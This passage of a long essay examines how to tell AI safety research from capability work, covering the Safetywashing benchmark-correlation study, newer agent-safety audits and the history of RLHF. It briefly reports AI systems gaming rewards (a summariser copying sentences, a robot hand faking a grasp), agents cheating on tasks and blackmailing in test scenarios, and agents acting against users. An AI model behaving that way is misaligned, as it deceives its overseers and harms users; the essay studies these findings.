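|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | −1.0 | 25 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 10 | −1.5 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.5 | 35 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 45 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 40 | 65 |

With only two capability tests, both get the same weight, about 0.71. Model D is 10 points above average on each test, which is 0.71 standard deviations, so its capability score is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1.0. This one score captures 85 per cent of the variation in the two tests. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

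$\rho = 1 - \dfrac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the gap between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. On the truthfulness test only D and E are out of order, by one place each, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. On the jailbreak test $\sum d^2 = 22$ and $\rho = -0.1$. A developer that trained a more capable sixth model could expect a better truthfulness score without working on truthfulness, but would have no reason to expect a better jailbreak score.

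### The 2024 results

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, separately from 26 chat models. All were open models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. The first component captured 78.3 per cent of the variation among base models and 70.8 per cent among chat models. To decide what counts as a high correlation, they measured the correlations between the capability benchmarks, which averaged 67.5 per cent for chat models. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

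| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
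| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability. Its main results for language models include 20 measures, if the three parts of WMDP count as one. Nine have correlations with general capability above 60 per cent, one is at 46, and the other ten are below 40 or negative. The exact share depends on how the measures are counted, since three of those ten are different attacks on the same set of harmful requests.

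The results at the extremes are more certain than those near the 40 per cent line. For 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 91 per cent for a measured correlation of 80 per cent, and about 2 to 68 per cent for one of 40 per cent. These intervals assume that the models are independent, which they weren't, as eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

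Benchmarks on the same subject could differ widely in their correlation with general capabilities. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern machine ethics, but ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. In adversarial robustness, AdvGLUE adds typing errors, paraphrases and other attacks to an older set of language tasks. Its correlation was 65.5 per cent, close to the 61.7 per cent for the tasks without the attacks. Jailbreak benchmarks, by contrast, had low or negative correlations. Among image classifiers, accuracy on a fixed set of naturally difficult photographs correlated almost perfectly with ordinary accuracy (97.9 per cent), but resistance to image changes computed separately for each classifier correlated negatively (−41.8 per cent).

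Sometimes the choice of formula made all the difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If $c$ is the model's confidence and $a$ is how often it is right at that confidence, then

$\text{Brier score} = E[(a - c)^2] + E[a(1 - a)]$

The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, but the second shrinks as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Suppose model X's confidence is always 60 per cent and 60 per cent of its answers are right. Its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model Y's confidence is always 100 per cent and 90 per cent of its answers are right, so its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Y has the better (lower) score, although X is perfectly calibrated and Y is overconfident. Across real chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 per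 cent correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1 per cent between accuracy and the square root of the first term.

Several of Ren's co-authors had helped build benchmarks that the paper tested, and the results did not consistently favour their work. Scores on ETHICS and the set of difficult photographs rose with general capability, while scores on MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and HarmBench did not.

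### Defining safety research by separability

Ren and colleagues proposed using such measurements to define AI safety, within machine learning, as research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". In the abstract for the conference proceedings, they argued only that safety research should prioritise metrics that don't correlate highly with scale.

Ren and colleagues offered the definition as a replacement for labels that depend on who did the work. They argued that research by a safety team or a famous safety researcher often counts as safety by default, even when it would look like ordinary capability research under different names. They also said that companies report metrics correlated with general capabilities to appear responsible, and that applicants describe capability work as safety to please grantmakers. Ren and colleagues distrusted arguments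 from first principles as well. For each disputed area, they gave plausible reasons for and against calling it safety, then showed that such reasons did not predict the correlations with general capabilities.

The case for the definition is that as computing power becomes cheaper, developers train more capable models, and any property that rises with capability will improve without special effort. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) concluded that safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain as models become more capable. The title refers to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which make good use of growing computing power tend to displace those that don't. The paper asked researchers to report the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark and to design benchmarks with low correlations. It also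 asked developers to claim a safety improvement only for differential progress, meaning a gain in safety relative to other abilities.

This definition would change which topics count as safety research. Silva and Oduro's count treats attacks on image classifiers as reliability research, but resistance to freshly computed attacks would count as safety under this definition because it is separable from capability. Both narrow counts include scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, as a safety topic, but both datasets that Ren and colleagues tested for it failed the test. The test does not apply to interpretability, the largest topic in those counts, because Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks. So the definition can't yet replace judgements about motive and subject, as it was meant to do.

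A result could also lose its safety label over time. Ren and colleagues thought that some older adversarial benchmarks may have measured something distinct in earlier models before scores on them came to track capability. Successful safety research could have the same effect, since the post describes the ideal as training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. A researcher who found such a technique for honesty would have made one of the most useful discoveries in the field, and honesty would then no longer be separable from capability. Dropping the label at that point is sensible for deciding what to work on next, but a label used to assign credit would have to reflect how things stood when the researcher did the work.

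### Objections and the authors' answers

A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A chatbot that gives false medical advice can injure someone, however closely truthfulness correlates with general knowledge. A high rank correlation also shows only that more capable models score higher, and their scores may still not be good enough. Ren and colleagues didn't dispute that such properties matter, but argued that capability research will improve them anyway, so safety researchers can do more good elsewhere. They added that better scores on these properties needn't lower overall risk, because the same models also know more about weapons. These are good reasons for a funder to support other work, but weaker reasons to withhold the safety label. A team that halves dangerous errors this year prevents harm, even if next year's models would have made fewer errors anyway.

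A benchmark can also correlate with capability because it measures its subject badly, a possibility acknowledged in a footnote to the post. GPQA is a likely example. Its creators hoped it would support experiments on how human experts can get truthful answers from AI systems more capable than themselves. A model's accuracy on the questions doesn't measure whether experts can do this, so the 77.7 per cent correlation doesn't show that oversight improves automatically as models do. Ren and colleagues have replied to this kind of argument. They say that the existing evaluations don't isolate any separate safety property, and that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight" for methods of improving mathematical performance. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the research goal is inseparable from capability.

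A commenter on the post, shash42, objected that a correlation across models describes how AI has developed so far, not what a benchmark measures. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have applied more safety research to them. If developers later removed weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive even though the benchmark had not changed. Someone could also choose the models to get a convenient result.

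One of the authors, adamk, agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding the safety problems that will persist with scale. adamk also suggested calculating them within a single class of models trained in similar ways. The class of model mattered in the 2024 data, where the correlation for HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks was −31.4 per cent for chat models and −79.2 per cent for base models.

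An experiment on a single model comes closer to answering the objection. If a new training method raises a model's truthfulness score from 50 to 60 and leaves its capability score unchanged, that is differential progress, even if truthfulness and capability correlate at 81 per cent across models. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing how further training affects a language model's safety, allows this kind of comparison because it includes a test of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues recognised that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on one model, but they doubted that a norm of holding the model constant would last. In research on corrupted images, early metrics controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them.

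Another objection concerns how much the scores vary. Ren and colleagues had mentioned the slope of a benchmark's scores against capability without explaining its role, and a commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that slope and correlation are closely related. For a fitted straight line and an ordinary correlation $r$,

$\text{slope} = r \times \dfrac{\text{spread of safety scores}}{\text{spread of capability scores}}$

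Once the correlation is known, the slope mainly shows how spread out the safety scores are. If five models score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5 on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100 per cent. But no developer could advertise a gain of 0.4 points as a breakthrough, and a method that raised the score to 97 would stand out. adamk accepted this and thought the paper could have explained it. A benchmark with such closely bunched scores is usually less open to safetywashing than its correlation suggests, although scores can also bunch together because the test is poor. On MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, most models already scored around 100 per cent, so its correlation of 46.7 per cent is not very informative.

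Negative correlations between capability and safety scores also need careful interpretation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help to design weapons and GPT-2 can't. WMDP works this way by design. Developers can't raise a model's WMDP score by making it more capable, which rules out that form of safetywashing, but an incompetent model would score very well. The test by Ren and colleagues would not flag this problem, because it detects only capability presented as safety.

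### Results on newer models

The 2024 correlations were based on models that are now far behind the best ones, and Ren and colleagues expected the results to need rechecking. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic studies, names *Safetywashing* as the closest precedent for its method but doesn't repeat the correlation analysis. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a replication. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, and measured capability by averaging standardised scores on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

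One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and label each as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. The benchmark's official score, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, correlated at only 0.16. As with calibration, the strength of the correlation depended on the scoring formula. It also depended on which models were tested, since the correlation for specificity had been 0.85 on the first nine models.

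The official score has another weakness. A program that labels every record unsafe finds all the unsafe ones, and its precision equals the share $\pi$ of records that really are unsafe. Its score is therefore

$F_1 = \dfrac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this comes to 0.690, which beats the scores of five of the 21 real models that gave valid answers. Low correlation with capability wouldn't make such a benchmark a good measure of safety, and Ren and colleagues had warned that it doesn't establish a benchmark's quality.

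Wang and colleagues also compared capability with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks across 20 models. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. When they added newer models, for a total of 40, this correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Chance could explain both changes, and the jailbreaks were different from those Ren and colleagues had used. Still, the results are consistent with adamk's warning that correlations from one set of models may not hold for the next.

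Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. This suggests that training choices matter, although Wang and colleagues drew no causal conclusion. Here too, incompetence can look like safety, because AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score.

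Cheating by AI agents may be a better example of a separable property. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a model's tendency to cheat to be unrelated to its capability, and that the institute's researchers suspected training methods instead. In December, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The worst result was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Because these two companies also make some of the most capable models,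 a correlation across the tracker's 20 models could suggest that capability reduces cheating when the real cause is how the two companies train, which is shash42's objection applied to cheating.

### MMLU, a capability benchmark by safety researchers

A benchmark is not labelled by whether the people who made it work on safety. Wang and colleagues used MMLU to measure capability, although it was created by people who also work on safety. Two of them, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, wrote the 2021 safety agenda with two others, and three of MMLU's authors later worked on *Safetywashing*.

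*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test to measure what language models had learned from enormous amounts of text on specialised subjects, and to find their blind spots. Existing tests mostly covered common sense and basic language skills. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions, largely from practice exams and other free sources, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Guessing would score 25 per cent, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent, and the team estimated that experts would score 89.8 per cent. The team expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", a description that fits a target for capability research.

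"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" includes some safety motivation, although its abstract presents the work as a test of knowledge and problem solving. Hendrycks and colleagues found it "particularly concerning" that models did little better than chance on law and morality, because future models would need to understand what is legal and ethical. They described legal understanding as necessary for constraining models that operate in the open world. They took some of the moral questions from the ETHICS dataset, and they warned that GPT-3's confidence could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. When the paper appeared at ICLR in 2021, its two keywords on the conference site were "few-shot" and "multitask", neither of which refers to safety.

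Other researchers adopted MMLU as a measure of capability. *UL2* (2022), which introduced a language model of the same name, reports that the model scored 39.2 per cent on MMLU, higher than earlier models. Ren and colleagues made MMLU one of their 12 capability benchmarks. Judging by its stated purpose, keywords and later use, the capability label is right, and safety researchers lose no credit they deserve. The benchmark arguably even sped up capability progress by giving developers a target. But testing whether a safety benchmark is separable from capability requires a measure of capability, and MMLU has served as one in both studies.

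MMLU questions can be used to measure safety as well as general capability. Accuracy on the questions measures general capability. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can be treated as a separate safety measure, since Ren and colleagues found that on MMLU it was only weakly related to accuracy. The 2020 paper that introduced MMLU reported both, so a classifier that assigns one label to each paper has to ignore part of it.

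GPQA's creators introduced it with oversight experiments in mind. Ren and colleagues tested it as a safety benchmark in 2024, but by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using it to measure capability. A citation to GPQA is therefore weak evidence that the citing work concerns safety.

### Why counts of papers miss evaluations

Many benchmark papers appear outside the main track of a conference. *Safetywashing* appeared in the separate Datasets and Benchmarks Track at NeurIPS, as did AgentDojo, one of the four benchmarks in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Two others, R-Judge and InjecAgent, appeared in the "Findings" volumes of language-processing conferences, which publish papers outside the main programme. Only AgentHarm appeared in main conference proceedings, at ICLR, so a count restricted to main tracks, like Silva and Oduro's, would probably include just one of the four. This may help explain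 why dangerous-capability evaluations are so rare in that count.

Other results never become conference papers. Developers publish many of them in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which reported pass rates near 100 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* describes how the two companies ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025 and announced the results themselves. NIST, the US government's standards agency, reported on its website that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks by finding solutions online in three cases, and o3 in one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, keeps a web page called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. It first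 collected the cases for a report on frontier risks and adds new ones as it finds them.

There are practical reasons to publish this way. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker already had results for models dated 17 and 18 November, and peer review would have taken months. The company also keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which would make it hard for a reviewer or another laboratory to check them. The results are still relevant to safety, but they are harder to verify and lack one of the usual routes to academic credit.

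Adding this material to the counts would create its own problems. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, so it could be counted as one publication, 17 or 78. Some of its benchmarks also fall outside the narrow definition of safety. InternetUA lists tests for ideological bias and for generating too much text alongside the one for cheating, so including everything on the site would make the counts too high rather than too low.

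Gray Swan makes its charts and data free to reuse, so other researchers could calculate a capabilities correlation for each benchmark, as Ren and colleagues recommended. Its suggested citation lists the company and the tracker but not the people who wrote the benchmarks, so researchers who use it to cite the cheating results give those people no individual credit.

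## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety work and as product training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method, has a history similar to MMLU's but with far larger commercial consequences. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind got it working on modern neural networks in 2017, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether the early research made AI safer or mainly helped companies sell it.

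### How RLHF works

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write down a rule for it. A summary is a good example. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with a language model that had already learned from example summaries of Reddit posts. They then improved it in three steps:

1. People read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better summary.
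2. The researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It reads a post and a summary and outputs one number, the reward.
3. The researchers use reinforcement learning to make the language model write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

The second step relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons between pairs into scores. If the reward model gives summaries A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

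$P(A \succ B) = \dfrac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, as with chess ratings. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2 (both scores are invented). The model then predicts that a person will choose A with probability $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the error is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the error is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and training pushes the scores the other way, almost three times as hard. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

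In the third step, the language model loses some reward if it drifts too far from where it started:

$R = r - \beta \ln \dfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to summary $y$ of post $x$, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a summary that has become 20 times as probable loses 0.3, so summary A would keep 0.9 of its 1.2. If it had become 100,000 times as probable, it would lose 1.15 and keep only 0.05. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on fairly ordinary summaries, and it may give high scores to strange text that no person would like.

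The formulas used in reinforcement learning from human feedback have no term for safety. The same procedure can teach a model to refuse requests for weapons or to write in a friendlier tone, depending on which outputs people compare and which ones they prefer.

### Learning from human feedback before 2017

Computer scientists were training programs on human approval long before anyone called it safety research. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people watch a program play Tetris and signal whether each move was good or bad. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the other learning programs in the comparison cleared five or none. Some of those programs eventually did far better, with one reaching 586,103 lines, but only after hundreds or thousands of games.

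TAMER already had a learned model of human reward, but it did not use reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the program looked only one move ahead and left the trainer to consider long-term effects. Knox and Stone noted this themselves and cited earlier work, including robot dogs that learned tricks from a person's rewards and a software agent that learned from users of an online chat world. In a second paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they gave practical reasons for the method: it needed fewer costly trials, and people without programming skills could use it.

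Comparisons came from another line of work, preference-based reinforcement learning. The stated motive of *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was to train swarms of robots, where an engineer may know what the swarm should do together without knowing how to reward a single robot. In its method, the program demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the program updates its estimate of what the expert values before trying something new. RLHF uses recognisably the same loop. In *APRIL*, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent behaviour in two simulations, one of a car climbing a hill and the other of cancer treatment.

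The older line of work was still active when safety researchers began working on human feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which appeared in January 2017, built on TAMER. It addressed how trainers change their feedback as the learner improves, for example by giving less praise for something it can already do.

### The 2017 paper and the question of who originated RLHF

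*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied learning from human feedback to deep neural networks. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. People compared one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A reward model learned from their choices, while the program controlling the robot or playing the game learned to maximize the reward the model predicted.

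With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on one driving game but failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

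The paper's abstract presents the work as a way to communicate complex goals to reinforcement learning systems, and mentions the cost of human oversight but not safety. The introduction links the problem to concerns about misalignment and cites the 2016 safety agenda, which shares two authors with the paper. The companies' announcements were much more direct about the connection to safety. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, called the work the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described it as representative of the work of the company's safety team, and The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) used the same label. Anyone who read the announcements would classify the paper as safety work, but a classifier that saw only the abstract could reasonably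 label it ordinary reinforcement learning.

Strictly speaking, Christiano did not originate RLHF, although biographical notes sometimes say he did. He and his colleagues wrote in their own paper that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the 2012 paper by Akrour and colleagues and a 2014 sequel. They also credited a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues with a very similar way of collecting comparisons. They claimed only to have scaled human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and much more complex behaviour. The earlier method had worked in small settings, with rewards that were simple combinations of hand-coded features.

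The description is fair in a narrower sense. Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper and led the team that later applied the method to summaries. The chatbots of the 2020s descend from that work, and he probably deserves more credit for it than anyone else. But a history that starts with him leaves out the people who first trained programs on human approval and rankings, much as reading lists on mechanistic interpretability leave out the language researchers of 2020.

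### From summaries to ChatGPT

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, training a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Kreutzer and colleagues had already used human ratings to improve translation, and Jaques and colleagues had used human preferences in dialogue and supplied the penalty for drifting from the original model. Böhm and colleagues were learning rewards for summaries at the same time.

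The abstract of Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper describes reward learning for language as a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". The paper also reports a problem that matters for safety, because a model that learns to win people's approval may not learn to do the task as intended. After 60,000 comparisons, the summarising model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The hired reviewers liked the results, possibly because they treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and the paper warned that the model might be exploiting this shortcut. OpenAI had seen a cruder case in 2017, when a simulated robot hand placed itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

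The abstract of "Learning to summarize from human feedback" (Stiennon et al., 2020) is about the quality of summaries. It argues that the usual training data and metrics are poor proxies for what people want, and reports that human feedback works better. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model about ten times larger that had only learned from examples. The safety motive is in the introduction, where the team wrote that longer-term concerns about misalignment were part of the reason for the work. They argued that a summary that makes up facts is fairly harmless and easy to spot, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems could be subtle and dangerous.

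The stated purpose became alignment with users in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied the three steps to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. The abstract begins with models that don't follow a user's intent, lists untruthful, toxic and "simply not helpful" outputs together, and concludes that such models "are not aligned with their users". People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

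ChatGPT followed in the same year. OpenAI trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection, according to the announcement quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

Of the four papers from 2017 to 2022, only the 2019 one has the word "safe" in its abstract, and the last abstract emphasizes alignment more than the first, so the abstracts don't show a steady shift from safety to commerce. The biggest change was in whose wishes the method served and for what purpose. In 2017 the concern was that a powerful system might pursue the wrong goal, while by 2022 a model could count as misaligned for giving a paying customer an unhelpful answer. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with any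 broader notion of human values.

### How "alignment" became a stage of training

Once companies trained chatbots this way, many researchers began to use "alignment" for the training step itself. Developers first train a model to predict text, and the work that follows is called post-training. In his textbook, Lambert, who has built RLHF systems at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, divides current post-training into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions by imitating examples. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, adjusts its answers to what people like, and is largely about style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then trains it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

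The November 2026 version of the book has a chapter on "direct alignment algorithms". The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023 and does without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that, for the best possible model under the penalised reward, each output's reward equals

$r = \beta \ln \dfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on people's choices in one step. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the difference in reward is $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$. Here "alignment" means fitting a model to people's choices between pairs of answers, whatever the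 answers are about.

Other titles use the word in the same way. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses "realignment" for something done to a language model, and its reference list includes a 2024 method for "model alignment" based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. *LIMA*, an influential 2023 paper, proposed that alignment mostly teaches a model which format to use with its users. Lambert rejects that theory because later training changed what models could do as well as how they wrote. He disagrees about how much post-training achieves, but he too uses "alignment" for ordinary training methods.

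This usage is reasonable, since a model that does what people want is aligned in a plain sense, but it makes the word an unreliable sign of safety research. About a fifth of the safety papers in both narrow counts are about alignment training, and a classifier that reads abstracts could easily misclassify a faster way to fit customers' preferences as work on keeping powerful systems under control. The reverse error is also possible, because a paper on preventing deception might be described only as post-training.

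### Did RLHF help safety or speed up AI?

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the early work as a basic version that had to be built before anyone could study its failures or test remedies. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few of them cared about the deeper problems with it, such as people's inability to judge work they don't understand. Proposed solutions, including having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also require a system to learn from costly human evaluations.

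He also thought the commercial effect was small. Models that only imitated good answers seemed to work nearly as well, and other companies would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable. Holding it back might have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated language models and then been surprised by a sudden jump in what they could do. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

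Critics in the safety community answered that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers with offensive replies, which are hard to prevent by training on good examples alone. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and set off a race between Microsoft and Google. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. The critic also cited as evidence Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. Outside observers believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

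Neither example settles the matter. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and based on a better model than the original GPT-3, so its popularity can't all be due to RLHF. The account of Bing's training was a guess, and another participant in the exchange noted that other models without RLHF had behaved better, which suggests that Microsoft had trained its chatbot badly. Ouyang and colleagues provide firmer evidence because they compared models with the same architecture. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. That is a large gain in the usefulness that customers pay for.

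The same experiment also supports Christiano's view. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on bias. Its scores on several standard language tests fell, a drop that the team called an "alignment tax" and later mostly removed. RLHF therefore improved some safety-related behaviour without raising general capability as those tests measure it, and the correlation test for safety benchmarks would not necessarily identify it as capability work. Critics are concerned with how quickly a more pleasant product draws money and competitors into the field, which such tests don't measure.

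Evidence since 2023 has somewhat strengthened the critics' case. Lambert reports that many companies doubted they needed RLHF even after ChatGPT, and that those which adopted it early gained an advantage. This counts against the claim that imitation was nearly as good. He also expects people to see RLHF as having led to later investment in reinforcement learning for large models, including the training behind reasoning models. Lambert has spent years building RLHF systems and may overrate their importance, but he has no obvious stake in the dispute about safety. Reasoning models get much of their training from automatic checks of answers, so developers might have built them without RLHF.

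If, as defenders of the work argue, others would have developed RLHF anyway, then the safety researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve less credit for whatever good the method did. Christiano answered that having RLHF earlier gave safety researchers more time to work on the next problems, though he conceded that this had gone less well than he hoped. Follow-up ideas such as debate turned out to need models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent the time on something else.

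The two sides' estimates were closer than their language suggests. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and the critic who had proposed the $10 billion figure estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates were informal guesses about the effect of the whole product, of which RLHF was one part. The two sides disagreed more about how much a few weeks matter, and about whether the race between large companies did harm that can't be measured in weeks.

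On the evidence so far, the critics have the better argument about RLHF's commercial effects, but Christiano does on whether to call it safety work. His team and its partners at DeepMind said in 2017 that they were working on safety, and they had a specific account of how the method would help. RLHF's later success as a product doesn't make that account dishonest. Not every later improvement to RLHF is safety research, however, as Christiano himself said. He wanted researchers to justify each project by the failure it would help to prevent.

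Researchers used the same formula to predict which backflip a person would prefer in 2017 and which summary people would prefer in 2020, and DPO still uses it. Over the same years, they labelled work built on it as reinforcement learning, safety, summarisation, alignment and post-training. A paper has a good claim to the safety label if it uses human comparisons to stop a model from hiding its mistakes, but usually not if it uses the same code to make answers sound warmer.

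## Where safety research is published, and the Alignment Journal

When researchers submit a paper, conferences and preprint servers ask for a subject area, which becomes part of the paper's record. None of the three leading machine learning conferences lists AI safety as a separate subject in its call for papers, so authors have to choose the closest subject that is listed.

### Subject areas at the main conferences

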